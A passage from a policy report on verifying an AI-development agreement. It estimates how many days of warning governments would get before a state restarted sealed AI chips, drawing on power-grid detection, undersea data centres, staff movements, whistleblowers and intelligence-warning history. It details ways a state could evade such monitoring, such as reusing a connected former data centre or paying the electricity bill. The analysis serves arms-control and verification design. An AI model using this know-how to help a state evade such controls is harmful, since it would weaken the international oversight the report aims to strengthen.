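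The case is encouraging about detecting small loads, but less so about detecting them quickly. Theft had grown for years before the programme, when BC Hydro was catching perhaps a tenth of the sites each year, and it took several more years to reduce. The feeder comparison began only after theft had started to fall. It also detects only unpaid power use, so a government running stored chips could avoid this check by paying the bill. Parshall gives only one rough figure for the time needed to find a single site. In Dagestan, Russia, locating an illegal cryptocurrency mine takes "from several weeks to several months", and a breakout from storage could be over by then.

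All of Parshall's results assume that the electricity data have not been falsified and that the site uses the grid. If the government planning the breakout controls the utility, other governments have no assurance that the data are genuine. They would need their own sealed meters, or a right to compare the utility's records with readings at power stations and substations.

### Data centres under the sea

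*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme form of hiding. In its scenario, 100,000 H100-equivalents sit in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed and draw 150–200 MW through a cable from the shore.

Once the pods were running, outsiders would have trouble finding them. At a depth of 35 metres in open coastal water, currents would usually spread the heat until the temperature change at the surface was smaller than natural variation, so thermal detection would work mainly in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but wind farms and ships make similar sounds.

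Teague and colleagues think observers would be more likely to detect an underwater site during construction or maintenance than from its operation, because satellites can track the ships and monitor the shipyards involved. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Few shipyards can make large pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues also consider underwater sites an unlikely choice because training clusters need frequent repairs by hand. Underground halls and disguised industrial buildings would be easier to use.

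That conclusion has an exception that matters on land too. If the owner lays the cable before monitoring begins, or as part of ordinary commercial work, there is no distinctive sign to detect. The same is true of a former AI data centre, whose owner built the connection openly and lawfully years before the agreement.

### From finding a site to days of notice

These studies examine whether observers can find a site, but not how many days before start-up they would find it. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. Parshall allows inspectors two years, and Teague and colleagues compare construction with operation without giving dates for either. Estimating the number of days from their findings requires further assumptions.

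Suppose the chips are in a warehouse and the owner cuts the seals on day 0, once a hall is ready. The restart then takes 24–69 days and the run takes 29 days. Suppose also that analysts need 30 days to agree on the purpose of an undeclared site, but only 3 days to interpret activity at a hall they already watch. The 30-day and 3-day figures are illustrative, and the other intervals below are this report's own estimates unless a source is named.

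At a new site, cooling equipment and a substation might be visible 90–180 days before the hall is ready. If analysis takes 30 days, analysts would recognise the data centre 60–150 days before the hall is ready. If the agreement banned undeclared halls of this size, inspectors could ask about the site as soon as the owner cleared the land, which at Ajman's pace would be about two years before completion. Without such a ban, analysts might identify a data centre and still have no reason to expect a breakout.

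**An industrial site with spare power**, such as an aluminium smelter, already has a large power connection, and its owner can free up power by cutting production. The chips still need racks, local wiring and cooling. At the speed seen in Memphis, installing these takes about 100 days, and the new cooling equipment might stand outside for the last 30–60 of them. Observers would then recognise the site between day −30 and day 0. But many industrial sites already have cooling towers, and a few more might attract no attention. The site's total load also stays the same if the chips use only the power the smelter gives up. The smelter's lower output would eventually appear in production statistics, but probably too late to give useful warning.

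A former data centre that kept its power connection already has cooling equipment, generators and a substation, so images from before and after the decision to break out look almost the same. The first clear outside sign is heat when the racks power up. On the restart schedule used earlier, this happens between day 19 and day 45, which is 5–24 days before the whole cluster is running. If analysis takes 3 days, analysts recognise the restart between day 22 and day 48.

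The next table gives the resulting warning times in days, based only on outside signs. The last row assumes that inspectors have cut the old connection by removing its large transformers, and that the owner has replacements ready and needs 30–60 days to install them before day 0.

| Destination | Recognition day, D | Warning time, W | Margin if R is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site | −150 to −60 | 113 to 248 | 23 to 158 |
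| Industrial site with spare power | −30 to 0 | 53 to 128 | −37 to 38 |
| Former data centre, connected | 22 to 48 | 31 to 50 | −59 to −40 |
| Former data centre, connection cut | −57 to −27 | 80 to 155 | −10 to 65 |

The connected data centre gives the least warning because all the slow, visible work is finished before the agreement starts. If seals on the warehouse report a breach within a day, they give 52–97 days of warning, compared with 31–50 from heat, so heat is mainly useful as a backup when seals fail or inspectors lose access. Heat gives the same 31–50 days for chips stored in place, since they too warm up 5–24 days before the cluster is complete. With a million chips and a 3-day run, heat would give only 5–24 days, even if the restart took no longer than for 100,000 chips.

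### Cutting or monitoring the old connection

How much time a cut adds depends on what inspectors remove. An owner can close an open circuit breaker in minutes and reconnect a cable in a few days. Removing the large transformers adds more time, because the owner has to bring in replacements weighing many tonnes and install them outdoors, where satellites can photograph the work. In the table, removing them moves recognition from after day 0 to about one or two months before it. An owner without spare transformers would also have to wait for new ones, which in 2026 could take years. Removing the transformers without restricting replacements could therefore add between a month and several years.

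Inspectors could also disconnect the gas main, because enough turbines to power the cluster could arrive in about 11 days at the pace of xAI's second Memphis-area site. The turbines' exhaust stacks are visible from above, but 11 days is much less notice than 30–60 days. The IEA already uses satellites to follow gas-power projects at data centres, according to its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, so watching a short list of closed halls for new turbines should be practical.

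Monitoring a hall's power connection is cheaper than cutting it but gives less notice. An empty hall needs little electricity beyond lighting and security, so inspectors could set a sealed meter to raise an alarm at 1 MW, enough for only about 600 H100s with their cooling. The meter would report within a day of the owner drawing that much power. A careful owner would probably set off the alarm by testing the cooling at high load before moving the chips, perhaps up to 30 days before day 0. An owner willing to risk faults could skip the test, and the meter would then show nothing unusual until the racks powered up.

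Some owners would want to keep a hall for ordinary computing, so they would have a legitimate need for power. Negotiators could then limit the connection instead of removing it, by having the large transformers replaced with smaller ones. A 20 MW supply could run many ordinary servers but only about 12,500 H100s with cooling. With that many chips, 10²⁶ operations would take about 234 days instead of 29 (own calculation). The owner could avoid the delay by installing larger transformers again, but the work would be visible.

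## Movements of technicians and researchers

Restarting 100,000 stored chips takes a few hundred people: tradespeople to install or switch on power and cooling, technicians to handle the servers, and researchers to run the training job. If the hall has kept its power connection, satellites will have no construction to photograph, so the movements of these people may be the only sign before a seal breaks. But most of them aren't needed until day 0, and an owner with other data centres may already employ them. The researchers have to start earlier, perhaps by months.

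### How many people, and when

A hall without power or cooling equipment needs the most people. The cluster needs 338 large items of electrical and cooling equipment, by the earlier count. If six people take ten days to place, connect and test each item, the work comes to about 20,300 person-days. That is 200 people for 100 days, roughly the pace in Memphis, or nearly 1,000 people for three weeks. If the equipment is already installed, 20–50 electricians and operators could probably switch everything on.

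The number of technicians depends less on how the chips were stored. Checking 12,500 servers at half an hour each takes 6,250 hours of work, or five ten-hour shifts for 125 people. Cabling a stripped cluster takes 80–250 people, as calculated earlier. Racking chips from a warehouse at 100 racks a day takes about 200 people if each rack needs four people for half a shift. The same people can do these jobs one after another, so 100–300 technicians would be enough in every case.

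The best evidence of how many researchers are needed comes from the contributor lists that companies publish with their models. Scher and colleagues counted 470 names for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 199 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. A government that repeats a known method needs no new ideas, so 50–150 researchers seems a reasonable estimate of the number it would need.

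| Group | People | Needed from | Needed until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades, hall already equipped | 20–50 | Day 0 | End of the run, in smaller numbers |
| Trades, hall without equipment | 200, or nearly 1,000 in a hurry | Day −100, or day −21 in a hurry | Day 0 |
| Technicians who rack, cable and inspect | 100–300 | Day 0 | Day S |
| Repair technicians | 15–40 | First racks running | Day S + T |
| Researchers and training engineers | 50–150 | Weeks to months before day 0 | Day S + T |

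All the figures in the table are this report's own estimates. They leave out guards, managers, lorry drivers and the builders of any new hall.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have probably already reduced the number in the last row. By late 2026 they could do much of the coding and some of the monitoring that a training run requires. Nobody appears to have published a figure for the smallest team that can run a 100,000-chip job with their help, but 40 people does not seem implausible. Agents might remain available under an agreement. The MIRI draft lets owners keep running existing models under supervision, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public. A team could run such a model on a cluster too small for the draft's rules to cover. Agents do much less to replace the people who lift servers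 and plug in cables.

### Repairs during the run

Large training runs break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have about 47 interruptions a day, or one every half hour, and about 37 of them would involve hardware (own calculation).

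Software has become better at working around faults. Meta kept the chips doing useful training more than 90% of the time, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reported 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 chips in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). But technicians still have to replace the broken parts. If each of the 37 daily hardware faults takes four hours of labour, the site needs about 15 technicians working each day. Network links could raise that to about 37 technicians, because at the five-year average life used earlier, about 55 of the 100,000 links next to the chips fail every day.

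An owner could do without most of this crew in a short run. If every fault disabled a whole server and nobody made repairs, a 29-day run with 37 faults a day would lose about 9% of the cluster's servers and take a little over a day longer. With 92 faults a day, it would take about four days longer. A 293-day run without repairs would lose most of the cluster. Even a short run needs a few people on site, because the failure of a pump or large switch can stop hundreds of servers at once.

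The arrival of repair staff gives little advance warning of a restart, because they are needed only once it has begun. It is more useful as evidence after inspectors have lost access. If technicians keep arriving in shifts at a hall that is supposed to be switched off, equipment inside probably needs repair, which suggests that the chips are running.

### Hiring, travel and housing

Construction workers are the easiest group to notice. Gizmodo, citing a Bloomberg story, describes "man camps" for data centre builders, which are temporary villages in remote areas like those the oil industry used before. Satellites can photograph a camp for 1,000 people. A site near a city needs no camp because the workers can live at home or in hotels. In either case, their arrival indicates only that somebody is building a data centre.

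Technicians are harder to follow. If an agreement had closed most AI sites, advertising 200 technician jobs in a small town would be conspicuous, but an owner with permitted data centres could transfer staff instead. At the failure rates above, a permitted site with a million chips would employ a few hundred repair technicians. If 200 of them moved to a sealed site, broken servers would pile up at the permitted site, and inspectors there might notice within days or weeks.

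Even so, technicians' movements give little warning. Suppose that 200 technicians gather for training 14 days before day 0 and analysts need 30 days to work out why (both periods are illustrative). Analysts would then recognise the breakout on day 16, leaving 20–43 days of warning for chips stored in place. A seal that reports within a day would give 35–58 days.

Security clearances could delay a secret restart. Classified AI computing needs a cleared building, cleared staff and no connection to the public internet, according to The Next Web (2026), so a secret restart would probably need these too. Background checks often take months, and a sudden rise in applications from training engineers would interest a foreign intelligence service that learned of it. But governments already have cleared people to draw on. The Next Web's article describes a partnership for classified AI work between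 the cloud company CoreWeave and Leidos, a contractor with more than 50,000 employees. A government that used such a workforce would have few new people to clear.

### When researchers stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States had a secret weapons programme because its leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. While serving in the air force near Voronezh, he looked through foreign physics journals for reactions to the discovery and found none, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He also noticed the missing American papers during this search, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

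Flyorov was right, more than three years before the first American nuclear test. But the silence did not show where the work was being done or when it would finish. His letter was also not Moscow's only evidence, since Soviet intelligence already had reports from spies in Britain.

Silence among researchers would be much weaker evidence of secret work under an AI agreement. Flyorov could draw a conclusion from physicists' silence because they had been free to publish and had a reason to. The MIRI draft would ban much AI research and its publication, so innocent researchers would stop publishing too. Restarting a stockpile also requires no research that anyone would otherwise have published. Silence would be more informative in fields that stay legal. If thirty specialists in networking for weather supercomputers stopped publishing and attending conferences in the same season, that would be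 a good reason to find out where they had gone.

### Interviews

The MIRI draft would have governments ask the researchers directly. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and say the group critical to frontier development is commonly thought to number in the hundreds. Wider definitions would include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or the millions who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

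Under the draft, the United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues' precedent for tracking employment is a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take only twenty interviewers, each doing about one interview per working day.

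If 50 of those researchers spent 90 days preparing a restart, about 12 would be due for their yearly interview during that time (own calculation). Each would have to lie, skip the interview or reveal the plan, and several absences from one former team would themselves be suspicious. However, the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would reveal their government's plans in front of one of its officials.

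The interviews should include technicians as well as researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest finding undeclared chips by questioning technicians with experience of data-centre construction. These technicians might also know of a hall that somebody has equipped and left empty.

### Whistleblowers

A researcher or technician could also come forward without being asked. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report an actual or planned violation in good faith. It would set up confidential channels that allow anonymous reports, void any contract that forbids reporting, and ban retaliation against the person's family and close associates. Governments would have to offer asylum and arrange safe travel. Nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection. The draft does not include payments to people who report, which some might see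 as bribing citizens to betray their country.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) comes closest to applying this idea to technicians. In its scenario, an evader trains a model on tens of thousands of small clusters in different places, and technicians have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that none of them would talk. Restarting a sealed stockpile is easier to keep secret, because the owner can do it with a few hundred people at one guarded site.

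*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could hide very rapid AI progress, lists leaks among the common objections and notes that the risk grows with the number of people aware of the work. If each of N people independently has a probability p of reporting the plan before day 0, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| People who know | Chance of a report if p is 1% | Chance of a report if p is 0.1% |
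|---|---|---|
| 40 researchers working with AI agents | 33% | 4% |
| 150 researchers | 78% | 14% |
| 150 researchers and 300 technicians | 99% | 36% |

The probabilities are illustrative, and the true ones would vary widely between countries. People are also not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff, watch them and tell them as little as possible. Technicians could believe until day 0 that they were preparing for a lawful reopening. The first row is therefore the most worrying, because AI agents reduce the number of people who have to know the purpose early.

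For chips stored in place, a believable report would still be more useful than any other sign discussed here. If a researcher reports the plan 90 days before day 0 and other governments take 30 days to confirm it, they recognise the breakout on day −60 and have 96–119 days of warning, enough for a 90-day response. If the report comes 60 days later, they have only 36–59 days.

Suspicions raised by staff movements may be hard to confirm. The draft allows inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours of a decision by its Executive Council, but the council decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. As written, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors might also find nothing forbidden, because on day −90 every seal is intact and the plan may exist only in a few people's heads.

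### Hidden chips

The most detailed public modelling of secret AI projects concerns chips that inspectors never find. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to locate nearly all AI chips and monitor their use. A supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips China could hide if it began diverting them a year before the deal.

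China could acquire an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation (80% confidence). The estimate assumes that both the Chinese diversion and the American effort to prevent it are competent. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range corresponds to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million (own calculation). Soon after publication, the median was 1.5 million. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000.

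Secondary accounts give rounder numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) states that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from their power use and from sales records. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is better treated as a bad case than a central estimate. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

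These estimates cover the start of a project, before anyone has had years to look for it. The authors think that others would very likely detect a project with 500,000 chips eventually, but they are less sure of this without future tools such as reliable lie detectors. They had different intuitions about covert projects and acknowledge that substantial uncertainty remains. Past smuggling suggests that the numbers are at least possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The smugglers evaded customs, which is easier than evading every intelligence service once an agreement is in force.

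The model applies poorly to a sealed stockpile. Its main uncertainty is whether anyone knows the chips exist, but a declared stockpile is already known. The model also assumes a slow race. According to Astral Codex Ten, the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, partly because the covert project has far less computing power than everyone else. Stored chips with a hall ready can finish 10²⁶ operations within 100 days of the seal being broken. A low probability of hiding chips for years is therefore almost no evidence of how likely declared chips are to be restarted in a month.

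A government running 500,000 hidden chips, five times the stockpile in the examples here, might not need to break a seal at all. Even a few thousand hidden chips would let its researchers rehearse large training jobs in advance and shorten the last stage of a restart. At the repair rates above, 500,000 chips would keep 75–200 technicians busy every day for as long as the project lasted, and any of them could reveal it during those years.

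## From a signal to a decision to act

A photograph of new power transformers gives no warning until someone works out what they are for and persuades a government to act. The delay has four parts: collection, which lasts until the evidence reaches analysts; analysis, which lasts until they conclude that a breakout is coming (recognition day, D); consultation, in which governments agree on what to do; and the response itself. Consultation and response together make up response time, R. Saving a day on any of the four parts adds a day to the margin, W − R.

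In the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, all four stages together took two weeks. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on the 14th, and analysts identified the missiles on the 15th. President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th, consulted his advisers for six days and announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. The blockade began on the 24th, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles on the 28th. Analysis took only a day because missile sites are distinctive. Most preparations for restarting AI chips look like ordinary business, so analysis would probably take much longer.

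Analysts also have to choose when to raise the alarm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an analyst who decides, each time new evidence arrives, whether to alert a leader or wait for more. Waiting lowers the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to respond. In the model, a correct alert that comes too late counts as a missed one.

### How much a signal proves

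Suppose that a government has a 1% chance of attempting a breakout in any given year. Suppose also that a certain sign, such as a large order for transceivers, appears in 60% of the years with a breakout and in 5% of innocent years (all three values are illustrative). In 1,000 such years there would be 10 breakouts, 6 of them with the sign. But about 50 of the 990 innocent years would have it too, so most of the alarms would be false. The chance that a breakout is coming, once analysts have seen the sign, is

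(0.01 × 0.60) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 11%

A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the chance to 59%, and a third to 95%. Each sign is 12 times as common in breakout years as in innocent ones, so each multiplies the odds by 12.

This multiplication works only if the signs are independent. Suppose that the second sign is a wave of technician hiring, and that most innocent orders for transceivers come from companies opening civilian data centres. Those companies also hire technicians, so the hiring might accompany the order in 80% of innocent cases instead of 5%. If it accompanies the order in 90% of breakouts, then

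(0.01 × 0.60 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 12%

The second sign adds one percentage point instead of 48. Blum and Paté-Cornell handle this problem by treating dependent sources as one. Analysts watching a stockpile would have to ask whether one construction project could explain the transformers, the cooling units and the new staff. A report from a researcher who has been asked to prepare a restart would add much more, because a civilian project would not lead to such a report.

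The absence of a sign is also evidence, though usually weaker. With the same values, a year without the sign has a 0.4% chance of a breakout instead of 1%. But silence can also be evidence that an attack is coming. From 27 November 1941, American listening stations picked up no radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers, and some analysts reported that nothing indicated the fleet had moved, although it was on its way to Pearl Harbor. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that the silence should have made an attack on Hawaii seem more likely, because an American study that March had considered it possible that a fast Japanese force would reach Hawaii without any warning from intelligence.

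The probability governments need before acting depends on the action they are considering. If an action does the same harm whether or not the alarm is true, and would certainly stop a real breakout, it is worth taking when the probability times the harm of a breakout exceeds the harm of the action. At 11%, the breakout has to be about nine times as harmful as the action, and at 59% about 1.7 times (own calculation). An extra inspection is easily worth it at 11%, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country might not be worth it even at 59%.

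### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had seen both armies mass at the front in unprecedented numbers. According to the interim report of the Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, it took the Syrian build-up to be defensive and the Egyptian one to be another exercise like earlier ones. Intelligence analysts interpreted each new report to fit a theory, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt.

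Dissenting warnings before the 1973 Yom Kippur War had little effect. King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, on 25 September, according to The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*. An intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack, according to Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. Colonel Menachem Digli testified that in the last week before the war he asked the head of military intelligence several times a day to switch on listening devices in Egypt, and that the head refused each time, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*.

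On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence still considered war improbable. At 03:50 the next morning, Meir's military secretary telephoned her with a message from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, who had met a highly placed source in London. The message moved Israeli estimates from "low probability" to near certainty, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*. At about 04:30 the head of military intelligence passed on the warning but said the attack would come at 18:00, four hours later than it did. The army had nine and a half hours to call up its reserves, and did so in haste. It stopped the invasion but suffered heavy casualties.

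The commission thought the army should have begun a partial call-up at the start of that week. It had not done so partly because the head of military intelligence had promised enough warning for an orderly mobilisation. The army had relied on this promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for a surprise attack on both fronts. Governments that expect seals and satellites to give them 90 days' notice of a breakout could make the same mistake.

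In May 1973, Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did that October, but no attack came until October. Betts (1978) notes in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with intelligence officers because of this false alarm, so he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right.

### Ukraine, 2021–2022

American intelligence officials did much better before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By October 2021 they had signs of a large attack. In December they estimated that Russia had 70,000 troops near the border and might increase that to 175,000. Commercial satellites photographed the build-up, including the support units that an invasion would need. Officials also noticed blood supplies moving towards the border, a sign that the army was preparing for casualties.

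According to The Intercept (2022), CIA reports in December 2021 and January 2022 concluded that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had not yet decided to invade Ukraine, and the agency became convinced only in February that he would. The earlier reports may have been correct, since one senior official thought that Putin was keeping his options open. A government preparing to restart its chips might do the same, and until it decided, even a perfect spy could not learn the date. American officials mentioned 20 January and 16 February as possible dates for the invasion, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

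The United States shared much of its evidence, but several allies were not persuaded in time. French military intelligence thought Russia would lose too much by invading, and changed its mind only the evening before the invasion. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also doubted the warnings. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, later told a reporter that the evidence had been overwhelming but that the Europeans were convinced an invasion "simply made no sense" (Taipei Times, 2026). The warning did not prevent the war, but it gave the governments that believed it months to send Ukraine weapons, train its soldiers and prepare sanctions.

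D can therefore differ between governments, and a joint response depends on the latest D. In the earlier 59-day example, a government with 29 days to spare would instead be 32 days short if it needed help from an ally that was convinced only on day 1.

### Why governments dismiss warnings

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of the Pearl Harbor attack is the classic explanation of how a government can hold the evidence and still be surprised. According to the publisher's page for the book, Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, several American agencies each had a few pieces of the evidence. Some pieces were lost among signals that pointed to an attack elsewhere, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed them. Evidence about a stockpile would be at least as scattered. A customs office would see the transceivers, a utility would see the request for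 power, and a former employer would see the researchers leave. An agreement could reduce this problem by having all such reports sent to one office.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, added that people do not rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion–which is usually too late" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A filing system cannot remove that delay. He also warned against focusing on familiar dangers at the expense of likely ones. Nobody has seen a breakout with AI chips, so governments would have no familiar pattern to compare one with.

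Betts is more pessimistic still, arguing that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He says the usual remedies, such as always analysing the worst case or appointing a devil's advocate, are impractical or create new problems. He also quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who points out that if an attacker calls off an attack because the other side has noticed, the analysts' prediction turns out false and they look foolish. The same could happen after a warning about stored chips, since a government that abandoned its plan to use them would have good reason to deny ever having had one.

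If Betts is right, better analysis can shorten the delay only so much, and an agreement should also depend less on warning. Isegoria reproduces a passage on nuclear strategy that makes a similar point about missiles. Missiles that can survive an attack do not have to be launched at the first sign of one, so protecting them is partly a substitute for earlier warning. The equivalent for AI chips is to make restarting them take longer. Removing network parts from the racks does this, and the added time does not depend on analysts being right.

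### How long responses take

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé doubted other countries would react strongly. Sanctions would deter cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might not want to endanger other policies over a breach that had already happened.

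Countries not threatened by a breach have even less reason to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and that East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. An AI breakout might unite governments more easily if they believed that superintelligence would endanger everyone, but governments that saw the breakout mainly as a contest between the United States and China might prefer to stay out.

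The next table gives estimates of R for each kind of response. The precedents are timed from the first breach or from the first clear evidence of it.

| Response | Precedents | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Cuba: 14 days to an agreement. Iran and North Korea: 25 and 53 days to reach the Security Council, without stopping either | Two weeks to several months, if it works at all |
| Sanctions | Iraq, 1990: 4 days to impose. Iran, 2006: 347 days | At least three months, including time to take effect |
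| Physical disruption | Cuba: 10 days to a blockade. Syria, 2007: about 5 months to an air strike. Iraq, 1990–91: 168 days to an air campaign | 10–30 days with plans and forces ready, otherwise about 5 months |

The estimates in the last column are this report's own judgements, based on very few cases. The speed of sanctions depends mostly on whether governments already agree. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq through Resolution 661 four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It did not adopt Resolution 1737, its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, until 23 December 2006, nearly a year after Iran removed the seals. Western governments sanctioned Russia within days of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine because they had spent months preparing, but Russia went on fighting. A 29-day training run would probably be over before sanctions began to hurt.

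A government may hesitate for months before acting against even a single building. Israel showed American officials evidence of a secret Syrian reactor in the spring of 2007 and bombed the reactor on 6 September. It was not yet running, so there was time to consider alternatives.

A challenge inspection, which one country demands because it suspects another, can be much faster. If the council in the MIRI draft ruled within a few days, the draft's 24-hour rule would put inspectors at the site within a week. But an inspection stops a breakout only if the owner gives up when it is found out. Otherwise the inspection mainly shortens the analysis, and the other governments still have to choose another response.

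For chips stored in place, a same-day seal gives 35–58 days of warning. Of the responses in the table, only fast diplomacy and well-prepared physical disruption can be completed in that time. Governments that recognise an undeclared new data centre from satellite images could have 113–248 days, which is long enough for all three responses in the better cases.

### Strikes on data centres

Some strategists expect governments to use force to stop a rival from building superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Neither side would pursue such a project, because each would expect the other to wreck it, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles.

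Published modelling of strikes on American and Chinese data centres estimates that they would probably delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The model forecasts how much computing each country will have, subtracts what the strikes destroy, and calculates how much later the country reaches the amount needed for superintelligence, allowing for better algorithms. Destroying even 90% of existing chips has little effect if factories keep making more every year. Striking the chip factories too lengthens the delay, and repeatedly destroying new data centres lengthens it further. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years or less. The attacked country could also recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to one leading company.

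These results are for a race, but a strike might achieve more under a halt. If chip production had stopped, nothing would replace the destroyed chips. The modelled race also has dozens of targets, whereas a breakout with 100,000 stored chips could depend on one hall and its substation. But training programs regularly save their progress, so an owner with a second stockpile could copy the half-trained model there and continue. The strike would then delay the breakout only by the time needed to restart the second cluster.

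Force also becomes a worse option as sites become harder to sabotage quietly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be "dangerously unstable". It adds that more efficient algorithms and training spread across many sites may eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. The lack of a target is less of a problem with a declared stockpile, at least while its chips are sealed, because everyone knows where they are.

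### Mutual warning as the aim of an agreement

An agreement could aim to provide warning even if governments cannot agree on a limit. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers one in which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both could continue developing AI, but neither would have to fear a surprise. Daley thinks this plausible if neither side expects a temporary lead to last. A government that expected a lead to be decisive would have little reason to give its rivals notice.

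The main objection to monitoring is that it reveals more than whether a country is complying. Records of chip use can show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A government that fears this will restrict access. Its rivals then doubt its compliance more and ask for more access, which makes the government more fearful. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed the inspections.

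One possible solution is for an AI system to inspect a rival's code and report only whether the code complies. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of MAIM, suggests that this could make governments much more willing to accept inspections. Daley is less confident, because even a series of narrow reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if someone compares them with its power use and hiring. Governments can also collect evidence without permission. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing.

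The objection is weaker for a sealed stockpile than for a working data centre. Chips that are switched off aren't running experiments that monitoring could expose, and a seal that reports "closed" every night discloses almost nothing new about a site whose contents the owner has already declared. Checking for earlier signs, such as purchases, staff transfers or spare power, is more sensitive because inspectors would have to look into companies and data centres doing permitted work, where the owner does have secrets to protect. Access to the earliest signs may therefore be the hardest to negotiate.

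### Agreed triggers

Governments can save time by deciding in advance what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a response takes 45 days, including 30 days of consultation. With same-day seals on chips stored in place, the response would finish somewhere between 10 days too late and 13 days early. If an agreed trigger cut consultation to 2 days, the response would take 17 days and finish 18 to 41 days early.

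The MIRI draft partly provides for this. Its council could order a violator to give up hardware, or recommend that other members take "Protective Actions" to stop dangerous AI work. Scher and colleagues want the council to rule within hours or days so that members wait for its decision before acting, though they accept that no agreement can stop a country from defending itself. Daley favours escalating consequences, such as extra inspections and then the loss of access to the other side's markets.

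The faster the response, the more harm a false alarm can do. The next table compares three possible triggers, using two independent signs with the illustrative rates given earlier (own calculation).

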